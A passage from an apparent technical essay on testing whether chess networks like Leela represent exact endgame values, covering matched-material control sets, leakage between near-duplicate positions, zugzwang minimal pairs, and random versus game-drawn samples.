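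In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson compared linear and neural probes on an autoencoder, a network that compresses the board from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder reached 99.7% accuracy, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly everything about the board, including whether White had a queen. Yet as training continued, the linear probe on those numbers became less accurate at detecting the queen, while the neural probe followed the available information more closely. A linear probe could miss exact values in the same way, which is a reason to try a neural probe as well, provided its baseline is a board model of the same design.

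Every position has an exact value, so nobody can withhold these values from training the way Pálsson and Björnsson withheld the bishop pair. A comparable control would be to train the same architecture on the same positions to predict only material balance. A probe for exact values on that network could use whatever the network builds to count pieces. If the probe scored as well there as on the original network, learning to predict game results would have added nothing that the probe could use.

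## Building control sets with matched material

A baseline probe measures how well material predicts the result in a given set of positions. A researcher can also build a matched-material set, in which each material signature occurs equally often with a win, a draw and a loss, so that knowing the pieces doesn't help a probe guess the result. No published study seems to have built such a set from tablebase labels, but chess researchers have used several of the steps for other purposes.

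### The procedure

1. List the candidate signatures and drop those with nearly always the same result, such as king, bishop and knight against king.
2. Go through every position of the small endings. For the large ones, put the pieces on random squares, discard illegal positions and look up the rest in the tablebase.
3. Keep one copy of each set of mirror images.
4. Drop positions with a check or an immediate capture, and wins and losses that take only a few moves.
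5. For each signature and side to move, sample equal numbers of wins, draws and losses.
6. Divide the positions into training and test sets, keeping near-copies together.
7. Hold out some whole signatures for a separate test.

The rarest result limits the sample. Let N(m,t,y) be the number of remaining positions with signature m, side to move t and result y. From each of the three results, the researcher takes

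$$n(m,t) = \min\bigl(K,\ \min_y N(m,t,y)\bigr)$$

positions at random, where K is a cap that stops the common endings from filling the set. Given the signature and the turn, each result then has probability 1/3, so a signature lookup does no better than a random guess.

Balancing wins, draws and losses discards most positions. In rook and pawn against rook with White to move, White loses only 0.41% of positions, so a million random positions contain about 4,100 losses and yield a balanced set of 12,300. With Black to move, a million positions yield a balanced set of about 602,000. Without the cap, positions with Black to move would outnumber those with White to move by almost fifty to one.

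Some endings don't have all three results. With king and pawn against king, for example, White can only win or draw. This ending needs its own two-class set, where chance accuracy is 50%, because in a mixed set a probe could use the material signature to rule out a loss.

A position without pawns has up to eight copies, because rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change its exact value. With pawns, only left-right reflection leaves the value unchanged (assuming nobody can castle). Haworth (2001), in *3-5-man mutual zugzwangs in chess*, keeps one copy by requiring the white king to stand on the a- to d-files if there are pawns, and in the triangle between a1, d1 and d4 if there are none, with further rules for kings on the long diagonal. Duplicates are easy to miss by eye. For example, Exeter Chess Club's *The simplest mutual full-point Zugzwangs* shows a white king on c6 and pawn on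 d6 against a king on c8, which is the mirror image of the position in the lesson *Pawn on the 6th rank*, with a white king on f6 and pawn on e6 against a king on f8.

Swapping the colours and turning the board around also produces a copy of a position. Networks like Leela turn the board to the mover's side, so the copy and the original have the same input. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe would be tested on an input it had been trained on.

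### Loose pieces and the depth filter

The value of many random positions depends on a piece that one player can simply take. David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016), in *DeepChess*, trained a network to compare positions from games between engines, and excluded every position where the next move was a capture. They reasoned that the opponent usually recaptures, so the advantage doesn't last. Tablebase positions don't come from played games, so the researcher has to exclude every position with a legal capture instead. This also removes positions where the capture would be a mistake, but a tablebase has plenty of others.

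A side can also lose a piece a few moves later, after a fork or a skewer. One proposal to Lichess was to count only wins whose distance to conversion is more than about six plies. The remaining wins would be better evidence of whether an ending is normally won.

Such a filter changes which endings are suitable. In queen against rook, it removes every win for the side with the rook when that side moves first, because these wins take at most three moves, or five plies. In rook against rook, it leaves only the wins that take four moves. The researcher should therefore recount the results after filtering, before choosing the final signatures.

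A draw has no depth, so a depth filter can't remove draws that come from taking a loose piece, such as those in king and rook against king. If the researcher discards quick wins but keeps these draws, a loose piece becomes a sign of a draw, which gives the probe a new shortcut. Checking wins, draws and losses for captures avoids this.

Syzygy tables store depth to zeroing, which stops at a pawn move. A twenty-move win that starts with a pawn move therefore has a depth of one ply, and a filter based on that depth would discard it. Endings with pawns need tables that store depth to conversion, or at least depth to mate.

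### Near-copies and data leakage

A tablebase contains every neighbour of every position. Moving a rook from h1 to h2 often leaves the result unchanged. If a random split puts one of these positions in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe can classify the second correctly by memorizing the first. This is a form of data leakage, in which the training data contains information about the test answers.

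DeepChess may have been validated on positions from the same games it was trained on. David and colleagues took ten positions from each game, labelled all ten with the game's winner, and set aside 200,000 of the 3.86 million positions for validation. They don't mention keeping positions from the same game together. If they chose the validation positions at random, each had on average eight or nine others from the same game in training, all with the same label and often with similar pawns. They argued that the network couldn't overfit because it almost never saw the same pair of positions twice, but the pairs were all combinations of the same 3.66 million positions. Validation accuracy was 98.0%, against 98.2% in training. Part of that accuracy might come from recognising games, but the published description doesn't give enough detail to tell.

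In an endgame set, the researcher can group positions by the squares of the kings and pawns, and assign each whole group to training or test. Positions that differ only in a rook's square or in whose turn it is then stay together. Positions that differ by one square in a king's placement can still be split between training and test. Wider groups, such as all positions with the pawn on the same square, reduce this problem. A test set of 10,000 positions in 200 groups gives a less certain estimate than 10,000 unrelated positions, so the researcher should resample whole groups to find the margin of error.

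Testing a probe on material signatures that were held out of training is a stricter control. For example, a researcher could train a probe on rook and pawn against rook and on two rooks against queen, then test it on king and pawn against king and pawn. Rules that work for only one ending wouldn't help much there. The results in the held-out ending have to be balanced too, or material can predict them again. A good score suggests that the probe found something the endings share. A poor score is hard to interpret, because the network might represent the result differently in each ending or play the new ending badly.

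### Levels of matching

Material is only the first thing to match. Each further feature that the researcher holds equal removes a shortcut, but leaves fewer positions.

| Held equal across the results | What can still predict the result |
|---|---|
| Material balance in points | the signature |
| Signature and side to move | king distances, pawn races, loose pieces |
| Signature, side to move and both kings' squares | the squares of the other pieces |
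| Everything except one piece's square | that piece's square |
| Everything except the side to move | the side to move |

Equal points are too weak a control, since they don't separate bishop and knight from two knights.

Giving both players the same pieces is a stronger version of this idea. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, generated 200,000 positions without pawns in which each player had the same four pieces. They had no tablebase labels, and the positions have too many pieces for complete tablebases. Instead, they applied seven random rotations and reflections to each board and recorded the largest difference between Leela's evaluations on a scale from −1 to 1. All copies have the same exact value, so if the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong.

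| Difference greater than | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.09% |
| 0.75 | 0.02% |

Material can't explain any of these differences. Leela's evaluation changed with the orientation of the board, which has no bearing on the result. Each evaluation came from a search of 400 nodes, so the figures don't describe the network alone. More search reduced the inconsistencies slowly, and 15.0% of positions still had a difference above 0.05 with 1,600 nodes.

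A researcher could apply the same check to a probe by leaving the rotated and reflected copies out of training, then running all eight orientations of each pawnless test position through the network. If the probe's answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the researcher can tell this without looking up the label. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a probe that only counts pieces gives the same answer in every orientation.

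Matching the material signature and side to move eliminates material as a predictor, but the placement of the pieces can still predict the result. In Shapiro's count of king and pawn against king with Black to move, the pawn can run in 75.7% of the wins and none of the draws. In a set with equal numbers of wins and draws, answering "win" whenever the pawn can run and "draw" otherwise is right 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than before balancing (85.8%).

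Removing positions with running pawns leaves 11,837 wins, enough for a balanced set of 23,674 positions, and the opposition and key squares then become the best predictors. The researcher could also match the squares of both kings. Two kings can stand on 3,612 pairs of squares, or 1,806 after removing mirror images, so 100,000 positions of one ending would give about 55 for each pair before dividing them by result. This is manageable with seven pieces, but with three it leaves only the pawn to vary.

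### Pairs that differ in one thing

The tightest control is a minimal pair, two positions with different results that differ in only one respect. Suppose a linear probe has to say which of two positions, s₁ and s₂, White wins and which is a draw. Let w be the difference between the probe's weights for "win" and "draw", and f(s) the difference between its scores for these two results. Then

$$f(s_1) - f(s_2) = w \cdot \bigl(h(s_1) - h(s_2)\bigr).$$

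If the probe ranks the pair correctly, it must be using some difference between the two sets of activations, because anything they share cancels out in the comparison.

Pairs that differ only in the side to move exist because having the move can be a disadvantage. In a reciprocal zugzwang, whoever must move does worse than if it were the other player's turn. *6-man Chess and Zugzwangs* (Bleicher and Haworth, 2010) lists a simple one from the tablebase for king and pawn against king. White has a king on c6 and a pawn on b7, and Black has a king on b8.

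With White to move, the tablebase value is a draw. The black king blocks and attacks the pawn, so the white king has to keep guarding it. It can do so only by moving to b6, which is stalemate because Black has no legal move. After any other move, Black takes the pawn.

With Black to move, White wins. The black king can't take the guarded pawn, and its only legal move is to a7. White's king goes to c7, the black king has to go to a6, and the pawn promotes on b8. This takes White two moves, which matches the tablebase's depth of two.

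Every piece stands on the same square in both positions, so a predictor that ignores the side to move must give the same answer for both and gets exactly one right.

A set built entirely from such pairs would be confounded by the side to move. Haworth counts 80 reciprocal zugzwangs in this ending, all of them draws with White to move and wins for White with Black to move, so the rule "White wins if Black is to move" would be right every time. The set also needs pairs in which White wins only by moving first.

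The following six positions, all with a white pawn on d6, supply both kinds. A short analysis confirms the results, which are given from White's point of view.

| White king | Black king on c8, White to move | Black king on c8, Black to move | Black king on d8, White to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| c6 | draw | win | win |
| d5 | win | draw | draw |

With the black king on c8 and the white king on c6, the position is a draw if White is to move and a win for White if Black is to move. With the white king on d5 instead, White to move wins by playing the king to c6, while Black to move draws by stepping in front of the pawn. Across these four positions, neither the side to move nor the white king's square predicts the result on its own.

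The four positions in the first and last columns all have White to move and differ only in where the kings stand. Their results again lie crosswise, so a weighted sum of the raw board inputs can get at most three right, as with the four queen positions. This holds for either way of storing the board and for labels from either point of view. Comparisons between turns are less safe. If the input marks pieces as the mover's and the opponent's, the white king on c6 uses different inputs on each turn, so a weighted sum can treat the turns separately.

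Minimal pairs don't replace the baselines, because a baseline with an input for the opposition would still get the pair with kings on c6 and c8 right without calculating any moves.

The depth filter can remove only some of the positions in such a design. White's win from c6 with Black to move takes six plies to convert, and the win from d5 with White to move takes seven, so a filter that requires more than six plies would keep only one of them. The researcher should keep or discard the four positions as a group. The pair with the pawn on b7 converts even sooner. The deepest reciprocal zugzwang in this ending, with the white king on b3, the pawn on g2 and the black king on b5, takes 18 moves and would pass any reasonable filter.

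Reciprocal zugzwangs are rare. King and pawn against king has 80, about one in a thousand positions, judging by Shapiro's count of positions with Black to move. Rook and pawn against rook has 209, and all endings with up to five pieces have 25,105 in total. Bleicher and Haworth found 906,952 with six pieces. Whoever moves loses in only 33 of the reciprocal zugzwangs with up to five pieces, and the rest are draws when one of the two sides is to move. According to *On Numbers and Endgames*, the vast majority of reciprocal zugzwangs in actual games are also of this second kind. A few hundred positions are enough to test a probe on one ending but too few to train it.

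Changing whose turn it is can change other features of a position. A pawn that has just moved two squares can sometimes be captured "en passant", but only on the next move. Switching the turn removes this right, and switching it back doesn't restore it, so pairs should exclude positions where en passant is possible. They should also exclude positions where the player to move is in check, because switching the turn would leave the player who has just moved in check, which is illegal.

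### Choosing positions that simple predictors get wrong

David and colleagues also built pairs of nearly identical positions by hand, one with a given feature and one without it. The features included an extra piece, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no opposing pawn can stop). David and colleagues report that DeepChess understood all of them, but give neither the number of pairs nor an error rate. These pairs vary a surface feature to test whether the network responds to it, whereas a control for exact values has to keep the surface features equal while the result changes.

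Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, automated the search for puzzles that Leela's network was unlikely to solve with simple heuristics. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which a small network with 390,000 parameters gave more than 10% probability to one of the solver's correct moves. Leela's network had to give each of those moves at least 50%. The small network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, so that the continuation was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5%.

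Filtering raised the share of puzzles in which the first move and the reply landed on the same square from 47% to 83%. The solver often sacrifices a piece that the opponent then takes, and the small network apparently did poorly on sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately and found that most of their effects were weaker where the squares differed. Selecting for difficulty can introduce patterns like this, so researchers who do it should check the remaining positions for them.

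For exact values, a baseline with material and king geometry could replace the small network. It is better to keep positions where this baseline gives each result about the same probability than to keep only those it gets wrong. With two possible results, reversing the baseline's answer would give a perfect score on the positions it gets wrong. If the baseline favours the player with more material, for example, all of those positions have the opposite result. After the selection, training a new baseline on the chosen positions would show what still predicts the label.

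Jenner and colleagues needed the large network to be right because they wanted to study how it solves puzzles. In a study of exact values, this requirement would remove the positions where the network's estimate is wrong, and those positions help to distinguish a probe that reads the estimate from one that reads the exact value.

Jenner and colleagues also used the small network to find pairs. They changed each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a change only if the large network's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the small network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. Of the changes that passed, they chose the one that altered the small network's overall move probabilities least. In an endgame version, the tablebase could replace the large network. The researcher would only move a piece, since adding or removing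 pawns changes the material, and would keep the change if the exact value changed but the baseline's probabilities barely did.

### What matching costs

Balancing changes how common the results are. A probe trained on the balanced set learns that wins, draws and losses are equally likely, which is far from true in most endings. If the researcher sampled at random within each result, a simple correction is possible. Let q(y|s) be the probe's probability for result y, and π(y|m,t) the share of that result among all positions with the same signature and turn that passed the filters. The corrected probability is proportional to the product,

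$$p(y \mid s) \propto q(y \mid s)\,\pi(y \mid m,t).$$

Suppose White is to move in a rook and pawn against rook position, and a probe gives probabilities of 30% for a win, 30% for a draw and 40% for a loss. Reweighting by Haworth's unfiltered shares changes these to 66.5%, 33.0% and 0.5%. The probe's top guess changes from a loss to a win, so accuracy measured on the balanced set doesn't apply to ordinary positions.

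Giving every signature the same number of positions has a similar effect. An ending that players almost never reach then counts as much as rook and pawn against rook, and if there are many such endings, they determine the average. Reporting the score for each signature lets readers see when this happens.

A low probe score on hard pairs is also ambiguous, because the network itself may misjudge them. In one of Haque and colleagues' positions, Leela's value head rated a king move that only draws above one that wins. A probe that read the network's estimate perfectly would rank those two positions wrongly. The researcher should therefore record how often the value head ranks each pair correctly. If the value head does well and the probe does badly, the probe is missing something that the network represents. If both do badly, the network is probably weak on those pairs, but it may still determine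 the result correctly in easier positions.

### Matching or statistical adjustment

A researcher can also keep all the positions and allow for material in the analysis. Conditional probing does so by giving the probe the surface features along with the activations. Another method gives each position a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{3\,p(y \mid m,t)},$$

so that the three results count equally within each signature and turn. In rook and pawn against rook with White to move, a win then has a weight of 0.5, a draw 1 and a loss 81.

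Weighting keeps every position, but the large weights make the estimate noisy. A common measure of the information left is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For a million positions of this ending, it is about 36,000, compared with the 12,300 positions that equal sampling keeps. This advantage matters if computing activations takes a lot of compute or the ending is small. Otherwise, the researcher can look up more positions.

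Matching doesn't depend on a model of how material affects the result. If the results are equally common within each signature and turn, no function of the signature and turn can predict them better than chance. Giving the features to a linear probe doesn't guarantee this, because a weighted sum of piece counts can't reproduce the most common result for every signature. If the activations contain combinations of piece counts that the baseline features lack, conditional probing measures a gain from the activations that still comes only from material.

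The two methods also treat one-sided endings differently. If White wins every position with a certain signature, matching excludes that ending, and the gap in the set is easy to see. A regression on piece counts still includes the ending and estimates from other endings what a draw there would look like, which can't be checked because the ending has no draws.

Matching works better than adjustment for a few discrete features with a strong effect, such as the material signature and the side to move. Adjustment is better for a long list of distances, because too few positions agree on all of them to make matching practical. It also suits a study of how much the activations add in ordinary positions, since it keeps the results in their usual proportions. A sensible test of value computation matches the material signature and side to move exactly, then adds the king squares, distances and loose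 pieces as probe inputs within the matched set.

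## Random legal positions or positions from real games

A researcher can draw endgame positions at random from a tablebase, or take them from played games and look up their exact values. The labels are equally reliable, but the two samples answer different questions. A random sample measures how well a probe does over all legal arrangements of the pieces, including many that no player would ever reach. A sample from games measures how well it does on positions like those the network meets. If D(s) is the probability of drawing position s, y(s) its exact value and ŷ(s) the probe's answer, the accuracy is

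$$A_D = \sum_s D(s)\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(s) = y(s)\bigr].$$

Like the signature-only accuracy, this number can change while the network and the probe stay the same, because D determines how much each position counts.

### The endings that players reach

Pascutto (2018), in *7 men endgame statistics*, asked other chess programmers which seven-piece endings are most common. A user called Ferdy answered with counts from 13,500 engine games and 12,363 human games in which both players were rated at least 2400. Each game contributed at most one position. Ferdy's percentages imply that about 57% of the engine games reached a seven-piece ending, but only 14% of the human games did. He explains that nobody stopped the engine games early to award a result.

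The table gives the approximate share of all legal seven-piece positions that each of five endings makes up. Each share is the number of ways to place the ending's pieces, divided by revoof's total of 4.2 × 10^14.

| Ending | Share of legal positions | Share in engine games | Share in human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRPPvKRP | 0.14% | 15.24% | 33.01% |
| KBPPvKBP | 0.14% | 4.02% | 4.60% |
| KPPPvKPP | 0.012% | 4.01% | 4.60% |
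| KQPPPvKP | 0.034% | 1.89% | 0.00% |
| KRBPvKBN | 0.50% | 0.07% | 0.06% |

The shares in the second column are somewhat too high because they include illegal placements. *Tablebase suggestion* (syzygy, 2026) quotes Kirill Kryukov's exact count of 64,513,180,757,427 legal positions for the eight-piece ending KRBPvKRNP. The method used for the second column gives 9.0 × 10^13 placements, so about 28% of them are illegal.

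Rook and two pawns against rook and pawn is more than 200 times as common in human games as in a random sample. Rook, bishop and pawn against bishop and knight has one of the largest tables, yet only six of the roughly 9,300 games reached it. Kirill Kryukov's *Number of Chess endgames* lists 1,001 seven-piece signatures, and more than 600 of them don't occur in either set of games.

A "random" sample can make either every position or every material signature equally likely, and the two methods give different proportions of endings. Sampling positions equally favours endings with many different pieces, since identical pieces are interchangeable and produce fewer distinct positions. The largest eight-piece ending, KRBNPvKBN, has 87 trillion positions, or 0.23% of the total, but it would make up only 0.04% of a sample that weights all 2,520 signatures equally.

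### Checks, loose pieces and odd material

The 28% of placements that are illegal also give an estimate of how often random positions contain a check. A placement is usually illegal because the player who has just moved is in check. Random placement exposes both kings to check about equally, so the player to move should be in check in roughly a quarter of the legal positions. This is probably far more than in games, where most moves don't give check, so a baseline without an input for checks would miss more on a random sample than on one from games.

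Players also tend to defend or move a piece that the opponent is attacking, whereas random placement often leaves it hanging. Positions from games still need filtering, because some occur halfway through an exchange. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, describe a way to filter training positions for a xiangqi (Chinese chess) engine. They start with positions from 44,000 grandmaster games and 30,000 engine games and try every legal move in each. They discard the resulting position if a king is in check, if a search that follows captures changes the evaluation by more than 0.6 pawns, or if an ordinary search changes it by more than 0.7.

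Tan and Watkinson Medina report that unstable positions make training converge worse or not at all, but give no figures for this comparison. They also warn against a dataset in which material is always level, because an engine trained on it wouldn't learn that losing two rooks is bad. The same could happen to a probe trained only on close endings.

Some material hardly ever occurs in play. Of the 1,001 seven-piece signatures, 374 give one player more queens, rooks, bishops or knights than at the start of a game, which is possible only through promotion. In Ferdy's counts, such endings account for about 1% of the engine cases and only one human case. The signature also doesn't record the colour of a bishop's square. Two white bishops on random squares share a square colour 49% of the time, but in a game this requires promoting a pawn to a bishop. Two bishops on the same colour can't force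 mate, so in king and two bishops against king, a probe can predict most results in a random sample by comparing the colours of the bishops' squares.

Random positions also put the kings in unusual places. Of the board's 64 squares, 28 are on the edge, so a given king stands there in at least 44% of random positions, whereas players usually bring their kings towards the centre or the pawns in an ending. Random sampling also includes extremely long wins. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes one in the partial eight-piece tables that takes 584 moves and counts as a win only without the fifty-move rule.

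Random positions have one clear advantage, which is that they are drawn independently. Consecutive positions of a game usually have the same pawns and often the same exact value. If a researcher takes k positions from each game, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's successes on two positions from the same game, N positions are worth only about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

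If a sample has ten positions from each of 1,000 games, and positions from the same game have a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 positions are as informative as 1,818 independent ones. Taking one position per game, as Ferdy did, avoids this correlation and stops long games from dominating the sample. If the sample includes several positions per game, they have to be kept on the same side of the split, like other near-copies.

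### How play selects positions

A position occurs in a real game only if both players choose moves that lead to it and neither resigns first. In the table, a queen and three pawns against a lone pawn occurred in 145 engine games and no human ones, because a strong player resigns rather than continue against an extra queen. Rook and three pawns against pawn occurred 94 times in engine games and once in human games. A comment under *Endgame Percentages* argues that resignation also inflates the share of rook endings, because the loser resigns when a pawn is about to promote and the queen ending that would have followed never appears.

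Resignation probably weakens several of the shortcuts that work on random positions. In king and pawn against king with Black to move, the pawn can run in 44% of Shapiro's legal positions. Few strong players would keep defending these, so the positions that remain in real games depend more on the opposition and the key squares. Material count is probably a weaker shortcut in real games too. The most common seven-piece ending in play has a lead of one pawn, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Rook Endgame* notes that many rook endings are reputed to be drawn even with one or two extra pawns.

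Players' choices about exchanges also affect which positions occur in real games. In *endgame frequency*, lucasart asked which endings a chess engine should have special knowledge of. One programmer replied that most engines already play rook and pawn against rook well, and that they need the knowledge to avoid trading into a drawn version of it from a won position. The player who is behind wants that trade. The endings in a collection of games therefore depend on how well both players judged them before trading, and weaker players will enter lost endings that masters would avoid.

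Selection can also create shortcuts. Suppose strong players resign when they are a rook down unless they see a fortress, a setup that the opponent can't break. Being a rook ahead would then predict a draw among the games that continue, although it predicts a win in a random sample. A probe trained on these games could learn to predict draws from large material leads, which is as superficial as predicting wins from them.

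Another new shortcut is the counter for the fifty-move rule, which is part of Leela's input. Engines may shuffle their pieces for dozens of moves in a drawn ending if the game isn't stopped early, so a high count suggests a draw. Random positions normally have a count of zero. A baseline for positions from engine games should include the counter as an input, along with a marker for repeated positions.

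A researcher has to look up positions to find the share that are exact draws, because game results don't measure it. *Chessgames Statistics* lists 34.12% of about 1.9 million games as drawn, well above the 13% of seven-piece positions that are drawn, but its figure includes draws agreed long before the endgame and draws that resulted from a player's mistake. The share of drawn games also depends on the opening positions. In a test posted in the thread *Tablebase suggestion*, 45% of 50,000 Stockfish games were drawn, and the name of the opening file suggests that one side started with an advantage.

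### Testing Leela on whole endings

Haque and colleagues ran the fullest published test of Leela on legal positions regardless of how often they occur in games. They covered the nine three- and four-piece endings they considered non-trivial, leaving out positions where no move could change the result. They compared two old convolutional networks from the same training run, a weak one after 60 updates from random play and a strong one rated 3062 in self-play.

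The table gives the share of positions in which each network made a mistake when playing without search. The strong network made no mistakes in the remaining two endings, queen or rook against a bare king.

| Ending | Positions tested | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPK | 8,596 | 4.5% | 0.06% |
| KRKR | 2,429,734 | 7.3% | 0.01% |
| KQKQ | 2,055,004 | 8.5% | 0.15% |
| KQKR | 1,579,833 | 8.9% | 0.25% |
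| KPKQ | 4,320,585 | 10.4% | 0.14% |
| KPKR | 5,514,997 | 11.7% | 0.24% |
| KPKP | 4,733,080 | 10.0% | 0.44% |

The averages depend on how the positions were distributed. In queen against rook, the strong network's error rate was thirteen times as high on draws as on wins, but draws were rare. If half the sample had been draws, its overall error rate would have been about 1.1%, more than four times the figure in the table. Resignation could raise the share of draws among positions from real games, since the player with the rook has more reason to continue in a drawn position than in a lost one.

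Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by what they call decision depth. For a won position, this is the number of plies to mate. For a drawn one, it is the longest mate the opponent could force after a losing move. In the four-piece endings, the strong network without search made more mistakes at depths with fewer positions. In queen against rook, 400 simulations of search left mistakes only at the higher depths.

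A natural explanation is that the network trained on fewer positions at the rare depths, but Haque and colleagues left counting the training positions at each depth to future work. Tablebase counts can't replace that count, because Leela's self-play games could reach a depth much more or less often than its share of the tablebase suggests. The reported error rates also cover only choices of move, so they are weak evidence of how well a probe could read exact values from the same networks.

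### A transformer on boards it never saw

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled which positions their network saw in training. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish's moves on about 528 million positions from Lichess games. Before training, they removed every board in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These boards made up only 0.43% of the data. They then tested the network on the kinds of board they had removed, and on artificial positions in which White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a bare king.

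| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Games, extra promoted pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Games, bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Rooks and knights against a bare king | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of material | 99.6% | 67.7% |

Mészáros and colleagues found that the network still followed the rules on unfamiliar boards but agreed with Stockfish much less often. Unfamiliar material may not explain the whole drop. With three queens on the board, many moves win, so the network can differ from Stockfish without making a mistake. In the puzzles, where normally only one move is good, agreement fell by less than three percentage points. The experiment compared the network's moves with an engine's preferences, so it doesn't measure how well the network judges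 results.

This experiment shows why probing random positions needs care. White presumably wins nearly every position in which it has several rooks and many knights, so a probe that counts pieces would be almost perfectly accurate on them, even though the network that supplies the activations chooses Stockfish's move one time in fifty. A probe could also fail on unusual material because the network processes it badly, even if the network determines the result correctly in familiar endings. Leela's training games include promotions, so extra queens probably reduce its accuracy less than this experiment would suggest.

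### The missing history

A random position has no game history, but Leela's networks take previous positions as input. In the 15-layer transformer that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines, 91 of the 112 input grids describe the seven previous positions.

That study probed positions from Lichess puzzles, which come from real games, so its researchers could download each game and replay it up to the puzzle. Only the positions they altered for experiments lacked a history of their own. A tablebase position has no game to replay, so the researcher has to put something in the empty history grids. lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela's networks, offers several encodings, including ones that repeat the current board or fill the missing grids with zeros. According to a comment in its code, the grid marking a repeated position may be wrong without the full history.

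Neither substitute for the real history looks like an ordinary endgame, since eight identical boards would mean that nobody has moved for seven plies, and empty grids normally occur only near the start of a game. The network may handle both well, but its activations could differ from those it produces in play, and a probe trained on positions with real histories might do worse on positions with substitutes, or the reverse. The real history can also help a probe for the wrong reasons, for example by showing whether the last move was a capture and so whether a recapture is probably due.

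Researchers can measure the effect with positions from games by running each one through the network twice, once with its real history and once with the substitute used for the random positions, and checking how much the value head's output and the probe's prediction change. The exact value is the same in both runs if the fifty-move counter is unchanged. When comparing random positions with game positions, researchers should use the substitute for both, since otherwise the missing history could explain any difference in accuracy. Another option is the version of this network that Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned for interpretability research, which doesn't rely on past positions.

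### Sampling both ways

A practical experiment would use both kinds of sample. The random sample would contain an equal number of positions for each material signature and side to move, as far as the tables allow, so that no ending is too rare to measure. The eight-piece tables that Lichess hosts aren't suitable for this, because they contain only positions with opposing pawns and so already lean towards real play. For the game sample, the researcher would take one position from each game and record its history. Leela's own training games are the best source for studying the positions the network receives in practice. Human games and matches between other engines are different populations.

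Both samples need the same baselines, trained separately on each, and results for every signature. The researcher can then reweight the random sample to the proportions found in games. Let A(m,t) be the probe's accuracy on random positions with signature m and side to move t, and g(m,t) the share of that combination in games. The reweighted accuracy is

$$A_{\text{rw}} = \sum_{m,t} g(m,t)\,A(m,t).$$

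Suppose a probe is right in 75% of random positions with rook and two pawns against rook and pawn, and in 95% of random positions with rook, bishop and pawn against bishop and knight. Its overall accuracy is about 91% if we weight the two endings by their numbers of legal positions. It is 75% if we weight them by Ferdy's counts from human games, which are 553 for the first ending and 1 for the second.

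Reweighting shows how much of the difference between the samples comes from the mix of endings and how much comes from where the pieces stand within each ending, which includes loose pieces, checks and king placement. If the same probe is right in only 70% of the positions from games, the mix of endings accounts for 16 points of the 21-point difference, and the placement of the pieces accounts for the other five.

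Sampling the same number of positions from each signature makes this estimate more precise. A million positions drawn uniformly from the seven-piece tables would include at most about 1,400 with rook and two pawns against rook and pawn, and these would need a third of the total weight, so the effective sample size would be below 13,000. Reweighting from games to all legal positions is impossible for the hundreds of signatures that never occur in the games.

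The weights need checking because published frequencies can split one ending between two rows or count one game several times. Ferdy's table splits at least one ending, listing 37 engine games under KRRPvKRP and 33 under KRPvKRRP, which is the same ending with the colours reversed. NimzoRoy's *Endgame Percentages* reproduces shares that Müller and Lamprecht compiled from nearly 1.7 million games, counting a game under each of their endings it passes through. It is safer to count the signatures in the games that supplied the positions.

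The last step is to train a probe on each sample and test it on the other, with the same signatures in both. A probe that learned to rely on loose pieces in random positions would do much worse on games, where players have usually dealt with them. Similarly, a probe trained on games might use the fifty-move counter, which would not help it on random positions. The baselines should be tested the same way, because their drop in accuracy shows how much of the probe's drop surface features alone can explain. If the probe's accuracy drops much more than theirs, the network may be representing the unfamiliar positions differently. Comparing the value head's accuracy on the two samples would show whether the network's evaluations are also less accurate on those positions.

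## What accuracy beyond the controls shows

Suppose a probe on a matched-material set beats every baseline, including the board model and the untrained network. Material can't explain its score, but the probe may still rely on a shortcut that no baseline included, such as whether the mover can fork two pieces. It may read the network's own estimate, which is often right but fallible. Or the network may have determined the exact value, perhaps without using it to choose a move. These readings predict different results in further tests:

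| Test | Untested shortcut | Network's estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions where the value head is wrong | right where the shortcut happens to work | usually wrong too | usually right |
| Longer wins | depends on the shortcut, often worse | better or worse along with the value head | may hold up where the value head gets worse |
| Changing the activations along the probe's direction | value output may not change | value output changes | value output changes if the network uses the value |

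### Where the value head disagrees with the tablebase

Leela's value head suits this comparison because it outputs the same three classes as the labels. It also works from an average over the squares, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) confirms for BT4, and a linear probe can use the same average. The probe learns from tablebase results, whereas the head learned from game results.

The researcher first has to decide when the head is wrong. A 35% chance of winning in a won position may accurately forecast how games end. For a fair comparison, the researcher therefore fits a small model on the probe's training positions to convert the head's three probabilities into a tablebase result, then counts the errors that remain on the test positions. The labels should follow the fifty-move rule, or cursed wins will look like head errors.

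Take an invented test set of 10,000 positions. The adjusted value head is right in 9,000 of them, and so are two different probes.

| | Correct where the head is right (9,000) | Correct where the head is wrong (1,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 8,950 | 50 | 90% |
| Probe B | 8,500 | 500 | 90% |

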